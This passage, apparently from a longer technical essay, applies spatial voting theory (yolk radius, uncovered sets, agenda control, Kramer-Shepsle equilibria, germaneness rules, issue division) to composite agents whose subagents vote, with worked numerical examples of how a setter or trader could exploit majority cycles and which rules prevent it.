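For any current outcome, at least one side of the triangle lies on a line that is at least r away from the outcome and has the outcome and the centre on the same side. The setter reflects the outcome across this line. If the outcome is a distance h from the line, the reflection adds 4rh to its squared distance from the centre. Since h is at least r, each reflection adds at least 4r², or about 5.8. The setter has to stop slightly short of the exact mirror image to win the vote, but can make the shortfall as small as necessary. The distance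 from the centre therefore grows without limit.

Eventually the outcome is so far away that all three subagents prefer the setter's target. The setter proposes the target and it wins unanimously, as (1,1) did. The target can be any point in the space, so every pair of outcomes belongs to some cycle.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list what a setter needs to use this power. The setter has to know everybody's preferences and be free to make as many proposals as necessary, however different from one another. The voters have to support any proposal that is better for them, however slightly, without considering later votes. If all the subagents in the path above ignored improvements smaller than 0.2, none of the three outward moves would pass, though the setter might find a different path.

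### The yolk

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that cycles would stay small and matter little in practice. McKelvey's theorem later contradicted this by showing that a cycle can include any outcome. But Miller credits Tullock with an early version of the idea that majorities usually balance around a fairly small central region, which does limit the setter.

A median line is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it. If all the median lines pass through one point, that point is the core. If they don't, political scientists measure how far they are from meeting at one point by the radius of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. With three subagents, the median lines are the sides of the triangle and every line that passes through one ideal point and crosses the opposite side. The yolk is therefore the circle inside the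 triangle that touches all three sides, with centre (1.65, 1.65) and radius 1.20.

A single vote can move the outcome at most 2r further from the yolk's centre. If a proposal y beats the current outcome x, a majority of ideal points lie on y's side of the line halfway between them, so the parallel median line can't lie on x's side. The yolk intersects that median line, so it contains a point p at least as close to y as to x. Since p is at most r from the centre, y is at most r further from the centre than from p, and x is at most r closer to the centre than to p. Therefore y is at most 2r further from the centre than x is.

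For A, B and C, this limit is 2.40 per vote. The path above starts 0.92 from the centre and then moves to distances of 3.18, 4.75 and 6.77, so its outward gains of 2.26, 1.57 and 2.03 are close to the maximum. To take this agent 100 units from the centre, a setter would need at least 42 votes, and the outcomes would have to swing from one side of the triangle to the other. Feld and colleagues calculated that if proposals may differ from the status quo by at most six yolk radii, one vote can move the outcome outward by only 0.58 radii instead of 2 at a distance of 10 radii from the centre, and by only 0.20 at 30.

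The yolk also limits the fees that a trader can charge. Suppose the agent is at the yolk's centre and somebody proposes a move in some direction. The median line at right angles to that direction is at most r away, so a majority of the subagents have ideal points no more than r ahead. The move cannot bring any subagent in this majority more than r closer to its ideal point, so no majority will pay a fee of r or more to leave the centre. For A, B and C the limit is 1.20, and checking each pair separately lowers it to 0.33. A designer could use this limit by starting the agent at the centre and requiring each subagent to gain at least that much before it votes for a change.

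*Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences* (Field and Grofman, 1990) applies the same geometry to a person who decides by an internal majority vote. An option always beats another if it is more than 2r closer to the centre of the yolk. A long cycle can still move far from the centre over several steps, but in a cycle of three options the distances from the centre can differ by at most 4r. The paper also derives a test for whether three given options can form a cycle. If a is the smallest angle of the triangle they form, a cycle is possible only if the centre of the circle through all three is less than r/sin(a/2) from the centre of the yolk.

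For (2,2), (2,1) and (1,1), the circle's centre is (1.5,1.5), which is 0.21 from the yolk's centre and within the limit of 3.14. For (10,10), (11,10) and (10,11), the distance is 12.5 and the limit is the same, so these three cannot form a cycle. If there are no ties, any longer cycle includes three options that form a cycle by themselves, so an auditor can clear a whole list of options by checking every set of three. Field and Grofman conclude that internal voting produces nearly transitive preferences. That is reassuring if the options come up by chance, but a trader will look for options that do form a cycle.

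### When the yolk is small

With more subagents, the yolk is usually smaller compared with the spread of the ideal points. In Miller's simulations with randomly placed voters, its expected radius starts to shrink somewhere below a dozen voters. With several hundred voters, the radius is about a quarter of its size in most small groups, and it then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters. Majority voting in a group that large behaves almost as if it had a core, but an agent with three or five subagents doesn't get this protection.

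Large groups can also have a large yolk if they divide into camps. Miller gives an example with 218 voters on one side and 217 on the other, similar to the parties in the US House of Representatives. The yolk is much larger than for an even spread of voters and lies against the inner edge of the majority camp. If one voter moves to the other camp, the yolk moves there too. A core still exists in this example if a proposal needs 230 of the 435 votes, about 53 percent, to pass.

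A common shortcut for finding the yolk considers only the median lines that pass through at least two ideal points. For three subagents this gives the right answer, because these lines are the sides of the triangle. *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting* (2024) proves that with two issues and an odd number of voters, the shortcut's radius is at least half the true one, but its circle can be in entirely the wrong place. In all other cases the shortcut can make the yolk look arbitrarily small, so an auditor who relied on it might declare an unsafe agent safe. *Computing the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games without Computing Median Lines* (2019) gives an exact method that avoids listing the median lines.

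### Subagents that look ahead

The subagents on the path to (−5.1,1.1) compared only the two outcomes in each vote. If they know the whole agenda, they can vote according to the final outcome each result will lead to. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast worked out how far this limits a setter who has to announce all the proposals in advance. Their paper was published in 1984 and first circulated as *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981).

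An outcome x covers y if x beats y and everything that beats x also beats y. Shepsle and Weingast proved that with a fixed agenda and foresighted voters, the setter cannot get any outcome that the status quo covers. The outcomes it does not cover are exactly those the setter could reach from it in at most two votes if the voters did not look ahead. Each vote can move the outcome at most 2r further from the yolk's centre, so the final outcome can be at most 4r further from the centre than the status quo.

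Starting from (1,1), this limits the setter to outcomes at most 5.72 from the centre. The outcome (−5.1,1.1), at a distance of 6.77, is out of reach, but the setter can still get (5.2,−1.5) in two votes. Suppose the setter announces a vote on replacing (1,1) with (5.2,−1.5), followed by a vote on replacing the winner with (3.9,3.9). If (5.2,−1.5) passes, it will survive the final vote, because A and B prefer it to (3.9,3.9). If it fails, B and C will replace (1,1) with (3.9,3.9). The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between (5.2,−1.5) and (3.9,3.9), and A and B choose (5.2,−1.5).

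Subagent A has voted to move from 1.41 to 5.41 away from its ideal point, because the alternative was 5.52 away. Foresight has reduced the setter's power, but the outcome is still wasteful, since all three subagents would have preferred (4,1).

The order of voting also matters. Feld and colleagues point out that in British and American parliamentary procedure, the status quo is normally included in the last vote. The final outcome must then beat the status quo directly, which rules out (5.2,−1.5), because A and C prefer the status quo, (1,1).

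Other procedures give the setter more power. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) describe a fixed agenda on which voting stops as soon as a proposal passes. Even if the voters are foresighted, the setter can get any outcome that a chain of majority votes can reach, however long the chain, by listing its proposals in reverse order. For this agent the list would be (−5.1,1.1), then (5.2,−1.5), then (3.9,3.9). If the voting reached (3.9,3.9), it would pass. A and B would therefore vote for (5.2,−1.5) if it came up, since they would expect (3.9,3.9) otherwise. A and C expect (5.2,−1.5) to pass if the first proposal fails, so they vote for (−5.1,1.1) and the voting ends. All three subagents like this outcome less than (1,1), even though they all looked ahead correctly.

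These results also assume that the voters know one another's preferences. *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information* shows that if they do not, the two-vote limit may fail. An option that beats all others can lose even when nearly everyone on the committee likes it best. A designer relying on foresight would therefore have to let the subagents see one another's preferences.

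### The uncovered set

The uncovered set consists of all outcomes that no other outcome covers. Each outcome in it can beat any other outcome, either directly or through one intermediate step. The set is never empty and contains no Pareto-dominated outcomes. If the core is a single outcome that beats all others, the uncovered set contains only that outcome.

McKelvey proposed the uncovered set to predict where majority voting will end up when there is no core. His *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social change* (1986) shows that it contains the outcomes of three different processes: competition between two candidates, bargaining in a small committee, and foresighted voting on an agenda that the members create. McKelvey also proved that the uncovered set lies within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre. Researchers have since tested the uncovered set's predictions in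 laboratory committees.

Feld, Grofman and colleagues (1987), in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*, reduced McKelvey's bound to 3.7 radii and found the exact boundary for three voters. A voter's ideal point belongs to the uncovered set only if the triangle's angle there is at least 60 degrees. The angles at A, B and C are about 61.9, 59.0 and 59.0 degrees, so the uncovered set is the entire triangle except for tiny slivers at B and C. McKelvey's bound gives a circle of radius 4.80, which easily contains the triangle.

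For this agent, then, the uncovered set rules out almost nothing except Pareto-dominated outcomes. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, found that foresighted voters may be able to reach only part of the uncovered set, but Feld and colleagues proved that three such voters can reach all of it. The uncovered set is more useful for larger groups. Miller examined many arrangements of ideal points and found that the set's boundary generally lay about 2 to 2.5 yolk radii from the yolk's centre, so the set is small when the yolk is small.

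### A setter who adapts the agenda

An agenda setter rarely has to announce every proposal in advance. Ali and colleagues studied a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. The drawback of this flexibility is that the setter can't commit to a proposal they won't want to make later. In this model, voters look ahead and everyone knows the number of rounds.

Their example has four policies, and the status quo is z, the one the setter likes least. The setter makes proposals but does not vote.

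| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The majority relation contains a cycle in which w beats x, x beats y, y beats z and z beats w. Also, y beats w and z beats x. If the voters did not look ahead, the setter could propose y, x and w in turn and win every vote. With foresighted voters and a fixed agenda, the setter cannot get w, because z covers it. The best available agenda is x followed by y, which produces x.

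If the setter can adapt, we can find its proposals by working backwards from the last of three rounds. In that round it has no later rounds to consider, so it proposes the policy it likes best among those that beat the status quo. A status quo of z then leads to y, y leads to x, and x leads to w.

With two rounds left and z in force, the setter proposes y. The voters know that passing y will lead to x in the last round, while rejecting it will lead to y. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so they pass y. If y is in force with two rounds left, the setter proposes x. Passing x leads to w and rejecting it leads to x, so voters 1 and 3, who prefer w to x, pass it.

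At the start, with three rounds left, the setter again proposes y. If it passes, the final policy is w, as shown above for the case with y in force. If it fails, z stays in force with two rounds left, and the final policy is x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they pass y. They then pass x and w in the remaining rounds, and the setter gets its favourite policy.

All three voters would rather have kept z than end up with w. Voter 1 even begins by voting to replace z, its favourite policy, with y, the one it likes least. But no voter can promise to keep rejecting proposals. If z were still in place in the last round, voters 2 and 3 would replace it with y, and every earlier vote depends on this.

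Ali and colleagues call a problem manipulable if, for every outcome except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. They prove that, with a finite number of options and no ties in anyone's preferences, a setter with enough rounds gets its favourite from every status quo if and only if the problem is manipulable. One round fewer than the number of options is enough. When the options vary continuously, a setter with enough rounds can get as close to its favourite as it likes, under a mild assumption about how voters treat ties.

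If the problem is not manipulable, the setter can get stuck at an outcome because it and a majority cannot agree on a better one. The setter may then do better with a fixed agenda, because it can commit to a later proposal that makes the voters accept an earlier one.

### More issues give the setter more power

With one issue, an adaptive setter has limited power because no majority will move the outcome from the median towards the setter's ideal point. With two issues, the setter's power depends on where that ideal point is. Suppose A, B and C vote on proposals from a setter whose ideal point lies strictly inside their triangle, such as (2,2). From every other outcome, there is a move that the setter and some pair of subagents all prefer, so the problem is manipulable. If the setter's ideal point is instead (4,4), outside the triangle, the problem is not manipulable. For example, the setter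 cannot move the agent from (2.5,2.5). That outcome is halfway between B and C, so no move suits both of them, and any move that suits A takes the outcome further from (4,4).

With three or more issues, almost every arrangement of ideal points is manipulable, wherever the setter's ideal point lies. For three issues, it is enough that no four ideal points, including the setter's, lie in the same plane. From any outcome other than its ideal point, the setter loses almost nothing by taking a short step at right angles to the direction of its ideal point, because the loss is proportional to the square of the step's length. The condition on the ideal points ensures that a majority gains from some such step. The setter can then tilt that step slightly towards its own ideal point, so that both it and the majority gain.

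This holds even if the voters nearly agree and the setter's ideal point is far from all of theirs. A small yolk would keep the outcome near the status quo if the agenda were fixed, but a setter that can adapt the agenda gets what it wants given enough rounds. The setter can also create this power by adding a third issue to a decision about two others, even if that issue is already settled the way it likes. A designer should therefore not let the part of the agent that chooses the proposals also decide which issues to combine.

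Side payments have a similar effect. Ali and colleagues prove that if proposals can also redistribute money among the voters and the setter, any problem becomes manipulable under every voting rule that gives no single voter a veto. If passing a proposal takes at most two thirds of the votes, the setter needs only three rounds. Higher thresholds short of unanimity require more rounds.

### Deadlines

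The setter's power in the four-policy example depends on everyone knowing when the voting will end. Starting from z, the setter gets y with one round, x with two and w with three or more. If there is no final round, the setter gets only y. Ali and colleagues take this case from earlier models in which the voting continues until the setter stops proposing changes or loses a vote.

Without a deadline, policy w is stable because the setter never wants to leave it. Policy x is unstable because the setter would immediately propose w and win. The voters know that moving from y to x would lead to w, and voters 2 and 3 prefer y to w. So y is also stable, and the setter can do no better from z than to propose y. With a deadline, the setter could offer x in the last round, and the voters could trust the setter not to replace x with w afterwards.

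A designer could remove the known deadline by ending the voting at random, with a small chance of stopping after each round. Ali and colleagues interpret the models without a deadline this way. But this protection disappears if the setter and the voters learn the stopping time early enough. When proposals can redistribute money and a simple majority decides, three rounds' notice is enough for the setter to get everything it wants.

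## Stopping the cycle by restricting what may be proposed

Every step of the path from (1,1) to (3.9,3.9), then (5.2,−1.5), then (−5.1,1.1) changed both money and time. If the agent's rules had accepted only proposals that changed one of the two, the trader could not have taken even the first step. Shepsle (1979) built a general theory of such rules in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*. Nearly thirty years of research had modelled voting bodies as individuals with preferences and hardly any organisation. Shepsle wanted to show how the organisation could make an outcome stable.

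### Committees, jurisdictions and amendment control

Shepsle divides an organisation's structure into three parts. A committee system sorts the members into groups that prepare proposals. A jurisdictional arrangement assigns each group the issues on which it may make proposals. An amendment control rule limits how the full membership may change a group's proposal. The vocabulary comes from legislatures, but Shepsle meant the theory to cover many kinds of organisation, and the members need not be people.

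Amendment control varies most in practice. Strand and Lang explain that in the US House of Representatives, an open rule permits every germane amendment (one directly related to the bill), and a closed rule permits none. Many arrangements fall in between. The germaneness rule in the examples below is stricter than the House's because it lets an amendment change only the one issue under discussion.

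A designer has to choose all three parts for a composite agent. B could be the committee on money and C the committee on time, or all three subagents could sit on one committee that handles the two issues separately. These choices lead to very different results, even with the same ideal points and majority rule.

### What counts as an equilibrium

In 1981 Shepsle and Weingast defined a structure-induced equilibrium using three sets. For any outcome x:

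- W(x) is the win set of x, the outcomes that a majority prefers to x.
- g_s(x) is the set of outcomes that group s may propose when x is the status quo.
- P_s(x) is the part of g_s(x) that group s prefers to x.

The outcome x is a structure-induced equilibrium if W(x) and P_s(x) have no outcome in common for every group s. This means that no group has a proposal that it may make, wants to make and would win with. A proposal that would defeat x can therefore fail to appear either because the rules forbid it to everyone or because they permit it only to groups that would rather keep x.

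Without restrictions, this definition yields no equilibria outside the core. Suppose each subagent is its own group and may propose anything. If some outcome y is in W(x), a majority prefers y to x, and any member of that majority is free and willing to propose it. So y is in P_s(x) for that member, and x is not an equilibrium. The only equilibria are outcomes with an empty win set, and A, B and C have no such outcome.

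### One issue at a time

The simplest structure that changes this is a single committee of A, B and C that may propose a new amount of money or a new amount of time, but not both at once. The outcome to check is the issue-by-issue median, the middle ideal position on each issue taken separately. The median amount of money is 1, as before. The ideal amounts of time are 0, 1 and 4, so their median is also 1, and the issue-by-issue median is (1,1).

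The table gives the squared distance from each ideal point to (1,1) and to five alternatives.

| Outcome | From A (0,0) | From B (4,1) | From C (1,4) | Prefer it to (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 2 | 9 | 9 | |
| (1.5,1) | 3.25 | 6.25 | 9.25 | B |
| (0.5,1) | 1.25 | 12.25 | 9.25 | A |
| (1,1.5) | 3.25 | 9.25 | 6.25 | C |
| (1,0.5) | 1.25 | 9.25 | 12.25 | A |
| (1.5,1.5) | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | B and C |

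The four alternatives that change one issue all lose by two votes to one. Larger changes to one issue cannot win either, because no other amount can defeat the median on a single issue. The last alternative, (1.5,1.5), would win by two votes to one, but nobody may propose it because it changes both issues. The same is true of every other alternative in the win set of (1,1).

One-issue votes also lead to (1,1) from anywhere else. On money, C has the middle ideal amount, with A below and B above. If C prefers the smaller of two amounts, so does A, and if C prefers the larger, so does B. A majority therefore always chooses the amount closer to C's ideal of 1. The same holds for time, where B has the middle ideal. From (5.2,−1.5), for example, A and C will vote to cut money to 1, and all three will then vote to raise time to 1.

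Since every successful proposal moves one issue closer to 1 and leaves the other unchanged, the agent can never return to an outcome it has left. A trader can still charge for the votes that lead towards (1,1), but cannot repeat the same round. The rule also breaks the original cycle by blocking the return from (1,1) to (2,2).

The statistician Joseph Kadane had already proved the general result in *On division of the question* (1972), which studies a common parliamentary rule under which a motion on several independent subjects must be split into separate votes. If the chair splits every amendment this way, the issue-by-issue median is the only outcome that defeats all amendments, and some series of successful amendments leads to it from any starting point. Kadane assumes separable preferences, meaning that a subagent's preferences on one issue don't depend on how the others are settled.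 The simplest version of the theorem also assumes single-peaked preferences on each issue.

The splitting has to be automatic. *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual for meetings, requires a motion to be split only if a member asks. A would certainly ask for separate votes on the two halves of (1.5,1.5), and both would fail. But Kadane shows that with three issues, every member may prefer some package to the issue-by-issue median, in which case nobody would ask to split that package.

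Kadane also proved that if one outcome beats every other, it must be the issue-by-issue median. So under these assumptions, a designer who is unsure whether the subagents have a core can adopt the germaneness rule without losing one that exists. For example, the five subagents with a core at (2,2) have a middle ideal position of 2 on both issues.

If preferences on a single issue are not single-peaked, the rule may not stop the cycle. Kadane shows that the votes then end up within a set of positions on that issue that beat all positions outside it, but they can keep cycling inside the set. For example, Condorcet's original three options make up one issue, so every proposal among them is germane and the cycle continues.

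### Deals between subagents

Kadane's theorem also assumes that everyone votes for the alternative they prefer in each vote, which rules out vote trading. B and C would both gain from moving to (1.5,1.5), and they could try to get there in two permitted steps. C would vote for (1.5,1), although it slightly prefers (1,1), and B would then vote for (1.5,1.5) in return.

The deal works only if C can rely on B. Once the agent is at (1.5,1), B is better off staying there, with a squared distance of 6.25 instead of 6.5. If the second vote is the last, B will break the promise, and C should foresee this and refuse the first step. Subagents that can make binding promises could get around the germaneness rule, so a designer who relies on the rule should not let them make such promises.

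### Committees of specialists

The result changes if different subagents control different issues. Suppose only B may propose changes to money, only C may propose changes to time, and nobody may amend their proposals. B wants 4 units of money, but a majority always prefers the amount closer to 1. If the status quo is between 1 and 4, B wants only increases and the majority will accept only decreases, so the amount stays the same. The same goes for C and time. Every outcome with both amounts between 1 and 4 is therefore an equilibrium.

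One of these equilibria is (4,4), although all three subagents prefer (2.5,2.5). B could propose cutting money, which A and C would support, but B already has its ideal amount. Likewise, C will not propose cutting time because it already has its ideal amount of time. This structure stops the cycle as reliably as the single committee does, but it can keep the agent at a bad outcome indefinitely.

### When an equilibrium must exist

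An equilibrium can exist even if preferences are not separable. The existence theorem for one-issue proposals needs the following assumptions:

- An odd number of subagents vote by simple majority.
- Each issue has a lowest and a highest possible value, and any value on one issue can be combined with any value on the others.
- Each subagent's preferences are continuous, and it always likes a compromise between two different outcomes better than the worse of the two.

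If every proposal may change only one issue, at least one structure-induced equilibrium exists. The proof starts with any outcome x. For each issue, we hold the other issues at their values in x, find the value each subagent would like best, and take the median. These medians form a new outcome M(x). A small change in x causes only a small change in M(x), so M is a continuous function from a closed box to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, M(x) = x for at least one x. At that point, every issue is at its median given the others, so no one-issue proposal can win.

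*Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces* (De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso, 2010) credits the idea to both Shepsle and the political scientist Gerald Kramer, who developed it independently in 1972. It calls the result a Kramer-Shepsle equilibrium. Shepsle's version is broader than the one above because it allows different methods of collective decision for different issues.

If preferences are separable, M(x) is the same for every x, so there is only one equilibrium. Otherwise there may be several. De Donder and colleagues give an example with five voters, two of whom have preferences on one issue that depend on the other issue. It has three equilibria, two at voters' ideal points and one that is no voter's ideal point.

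Even a single equilibrium does not guarantee that the votes will reach it. Suppose money, m, and time, t, can each be anything from 0 to 4, and three new subagents have these preferences:

| Subagent | Best amount of money | Best amount of time |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2t − 2 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 6 − 2m |
| R | 4 | 4 |

If a formula gives a number below 0 or above 4, the subagent wants the nearest possible amount. P's formula always gives the median for money and Q's always gives the median for time, so the only equilibrium is (2,2). But suppose the agent starts at (0,0). Q and R vote to raise time to 4, and then P and R vote to raise money to 4. P and Q then vote to cut time to 0, and then to cut money to 0. Each proposal changed only one issue, yet the agent is back at (0,0), and a trader could have charged for all four votes.

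An auditor should therefore check whether preferences are separable before relying on a germaneness rule to stop money pumps. The rule works for A, B and C because each subagent wants the same amount of money however much time the project gets. If a subagent's preferred amount of money depends on the amount of time, the theorem guarantees only that an equilibrium exists, not that the agent will reach it.

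The order of votes can also matter when preferences are not separable and voters look ahead. De Donder and colleagues describe a community that must decide how much of a public good to provide and where to put it. Nobody's preferred location depends on the quantity, but people will pay for more if the location suits them. If they vote on quantity first, they reach the Kramer-Shepsle equilibrium. If they vote on location first, some may vote for a place other than their favourite so that others will support a larger quantity afterwards.

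Issues that share a budget can violate the requirement that all combinations be possible. *Existence of Nash Equilibria on Convex Sets* (Banks and Duggan, 2001) proves a more general existence theorem that covers many cases in which one choice limits another. But a shared limit can create extra equilibria. If A, B and C could spend at most 1.5 units on money and time combined, every split from (0.5,1) to (1,0.5) would be stable. A majority would like more of at least one of them, but could get it only by cutting the other in the same proposal.

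### Rules that allow changes to several issues

A designer who does not want to forbid packages altogether can instead restrict the order of votes, the right to propose or the size of a change. These rules leave several issues open and offer weaker or different guarantees.

| Rule | What it requires | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo last | The final vote is against the status quo | A limited range of outcomes |
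| Committee's bill second to last | Amendments must beat the bill, then the status quo | A narrower range |
| Gatekeeping | A committee decides whether an issue comes up at all | On one issue, the status quo or the median |
| Take-it-or-leave-it package | One group makes one proposal, with no amendments | Usually one outcome for each proposer and status quo |
| Ban on small changes | A proposal must differ from the status quo by a minimum distance | Some stable outcomes if the minimum is large enough, but no certainty of reaching them |
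| Single convenor | Nothing comes to a vote without one member's consent | At least one stable outcome, the convenor's ideal point |

**Voting on the status quo last** kept foresighted subagents from ending up at (5.2,−1.5). Even if the subagents look ahead, the result must be either the status quo or something in its win set. *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* also reaches the general conclusion that agenda rules constrain majority outcomes even when everyone votes strategically.

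The range can still be wide. The win set of (1,1) consists of three regions that start at (1,1) and stretch almost to (4,4), (1.35,−0.41) and (−0.41,1.35). The rule also protects the agent for only one session. If the result becomes the next session's status quo, a setter can move the outcome from (1,1) to (3.9,3.9) in one session and to (5.2,−1.5) in the next, as before.

A committee can narrow this range by putting its own bill against the surviving amendment in the second-to-last vote. Suppose the status quo is (1,1) and the bill is (2.5,2.5). The table shows the squared distances.

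| Outcome | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (1,1) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Bill (2.5,2.5) | 12.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Amendment (3.9,3.9) | 30.42 | 8.42 | 8.42 |
| Amendment (2.5,2) | 10.25 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| Amendment (2.5,0) | 6.25 | 3.25 | 18.25 |

The amendment (3.9,3.9) would have beaten the status quo, but it now loses unanimously to the bill. The amendment (2.5,2) succeeds because A and B prefer it to the bill, and B and C prefer it to the status quo. No bill would have been completely safe. Since the agent has no core, a majority will always support some tiny change to the bill, and if the bill beats the status quo, a tiny enough change to it will too.

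The amendment (2.5,0) can defeat the bill. A and B prefer it to the bill, but A and C then vote to keep the status quo, (1,1), which A wanted all along. B can prevent this by looking ahead and voting for the bill, because the real choice in the first vote is between the bill and (1,1).

A gatekeeping committee can keep an issue off the agenda but can't control amendments once it lets the issue through. Suppose B is the gatekeeper for money. If B lets the issue through, the other subagents will amend any proposal until the amount is 1. B prefers any status quo between 1 and 7 to 1, so it blocks the issue whenever the status quo is in that range. Otherwise it lets the issue through, and the agent settles at 1.

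This range is wider than the one B left in place when nobody could amend its proposals. If B could make a final offer, it would cut 6 units of money to 4, and the others would agree. As a gatekeeper, B leaves the 6 units in place because a proposal of 4 would be amended to 1.

B needs foresight to see this. A committee that considered only its own proposal would open the gate at 6, propose 4, and end up with 1, which is further from its ideal than 6. Krehbiel's *Sophisticated Committees and Structure-Induced Equilibria in Congress* extended Shepsle's theory to committees that consider what the other members want.

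With a **take-it-or-leave-it package**, one subagent makes a single offer that nobody may amend, so it picks its favourite outcome from the win set of the status quo. If the status quo is (1,1), B would offer about (3.12,1.88) and C would offer about (1.88,3.12), each of which the other barely accepts. A has two equally good offers, about (1.09,0.27) with B's support and about (0.27,1.09) with C's.

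The proposer gets more when the status quo is worse for the others. From (−5.1,1.1), B can propose its own ideal point, (4,1), and A will accept because it prefers even that to the status quo. A designer who gives one subagent the power to propose should therefore choose the fallback outcome carefully.

Suppose small changes are banned, so that every proposal has to differ from the status quo by at least 3 units. No outcome more than about 2.9 units away can beat (2,2), so (2,2) becomes stable. For this agent, no outcome is stable unless the minimum change is at least 2.40, the diameter of the yolk. At exactly 2.40, only the yolk's centre is stable.

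But a trader can avoid the stable outcomes. All four moves in the cycle from (1,1) through (3.9,3.9), (5.2,−1.5) and (−5.1,1.1) back to (1,1) are longer than 4 units, so a minimum move length of 3 units does not prevent any of them. The rule blocks the small improvements that might have led the agent to a stable outcome, but still allows the trader's most profitable moves.

**Single convenor.** If nothing comes to a vote without the consent of one member, the convenor, that member's ideal point is always an equilibrium because the convenor will not agree to leave it. If B is the convenor, the only equilibrium is B's ideal point, (4,1). From any other outcome, B and one other subagent prefer a small move towards either the line through A and B or the line through B and C, and together they have enough votes to win.

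B can therefore get close to (4,1) with a series of proposals. Starting from (1,1), it can propose (3.1,1.9), which C supports, then (3.5,0.9), which A supports, and then (3.8,1.2), which C supports. This assumes that A and C don't look ahead. A convenor who does not vote may also face other equilibria. For example, a convenor with an ideal point at (4,4) could not move the agent from (2.5,2.5).

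Convenors can also have narrower powers. Fain's *The Existence of Institutional Equilibria and the Possibility of Manipulation* studies committee chairs who choose a straight line through the status quo and require the final outcome to lie on it, and shows that equilibria always exist under this rule. For A, B and C, preferences along any line are single-peaked, so each line has a median that beats every other point on it. If the chair chooses the diagonal line through (1,1), the votes will settle at (2.5,2.5).

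Of these rules, only the germaneness rule with a single committee leads A, B and C to one outcome that does not depend on the status quo or favour a particular proposer. The outcome still depends on how the designer defines the issues, as *Voting on multiple issues* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2019) shows for voters with preferences of this kind. It also lasts only as long as the rule remains in force.

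### Propose or Vote

*Propose or Vote* (Gersbach, 2025) describes an alternative in which each member chooses either to make a proposal or to vote on other members' proposals, but cannot do both. If only one member proposes, that proposal takes effect without a vote. If several do, a random draw selects two of their proposals, and the members who kept their votes decide between them. If nobody proposes, the procedure picks one member's ideal point at random.

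Gersbach assumes that the options lie on a line, that everyone knows how the ideal points are distributed, and that each member's loss is the square of the distance from their ideal point. With an odd number of members, the procedure then has an equilibrium in which only the median member proposes. Equilibrium here means that no member can do better by changing only their own strategy.

Suppose A, B and C use this procedure to decide on money. C proposes 1, and A and B keep their votes. If B also made a proposal, A would be the only voter left, and A prefers 1 to anything that B would like better. If A made a proposal instead, B would reject it in favour of 1 for the same reason. Neither can gain by giving up its vote to make a proposal, so the agent settles on 1 without holding a vote.

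An even number of members can produce much worse results. In Gersbach's example, the ideal points are −4, −3, 3 and 4. In one equilibrium, the two middle members propose −3 and 3. In another, the two extreme members propose −4 and 4, the middle members split their votes, and a coin toss decides. The member at −3 could also make a proposal, but would then lose the right to vote against 4. Proposing −3 would raise the chance of ending up with 4 from a half to two thirds.

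Gersbach's remedy adds an artificial voter whenever the number of members is even and puts all the proposals, instead of only two, through a series of knockout votes. Under some further technical assumptions, the only equilibrium is then the one in which only the median member proposes. Without the knockout votes, Gersbach rules out other equilibria with one or two proposers when the number of members is odd, but needs extra conditions to rule out those with three or more.

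The procedure gives no subagent a permanent right to set the agenda, but it does not solve the problem of several issues, because its results depend on there being a median on a single line. Since A, B and C have separable preferences, a designer could run the procedure once for money and once for time. C would propose 1 unit of money and B would propose 1 unit of time, which again gives (1,1).

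## Dividing decisions into issues, and what the division costs

Subagents A, B and C settle at (1,1) only because the designer made money and time the two issues. Suppose the designer instead has them vote on the total (money plus time) and the difference (money minus time). A one-issue proposal can now raise both amounts equally or move units from one to the other. The ideal totals of A, B and C are 0, 5 and 5, and their ideal differences are 0, 3 and −3. The medians are a total of 5 and a difference of 0, so the subagents settle at (2.5,2.5).

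The subagents' preferences are unchanged and the germaneness rule is just as strict, but the squared distance to the outcome falls from 9 to 4.5 for B and C and rises from 2 to 12.5 for A. Under the original rule, B and C could not propose the smaller move to (1.5,1.5). If they could redefine the issues, they would do better than that proposal without breaking any rule.

### The range of possible divisions

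The axes for the total and the difference are the old axes turned by 45 degrees. Turning them doesn't change any distances, so preferences remain separable. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, worked out every outcome a group can reach when somebody turns the axes this way. One of their examples is a university department hiring a professor. The department could vote on seniority and research method, or on political outlook and the breadth of the candidates' questions, and the choice of pair might change whom it hires.

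With three subagents, the median on each issue is one subagent's ideal position. The outcome is therefore the point where two perpendicular lines cross, each passing through a subagent's ideal point. If the lines pass through different ideal points, they cross on the circle whose diameter joins those points. For example, (1,1) lies on the circle for B and C, because C has the median ideal for money and B has the median ideal for time.

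For A, B and C, the possible outcomes form a closed loop inside the triangle. The point on the loop closest to A is (1,1), at a distance of 1.41, and the furthest is (2.5,2.5), at 3.54. A therefore does best when the decision is divided into money and time, and worst when it is divided into the total and the difference.

Feld and Grofman also found a limit on how far the outcome can be from the yolk's centre, however the decision is divided. The yolk touches or crosses every median line, so each of the two lines passes within one radius of the centre. Since the lines cross at right angles, they meet at most √2 radii from the centre, or 1.70 units for this agent. With m issues, the limit is √m radii. If the agent has a core, every division leads to it.

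Feld and Grofman conclude that the effects of dividing a decision into issues are often small enough to tolerate. This is reasonable for a large group with a small yolk, but they expect the division to matter most in small groups, and most composite agents would be small.

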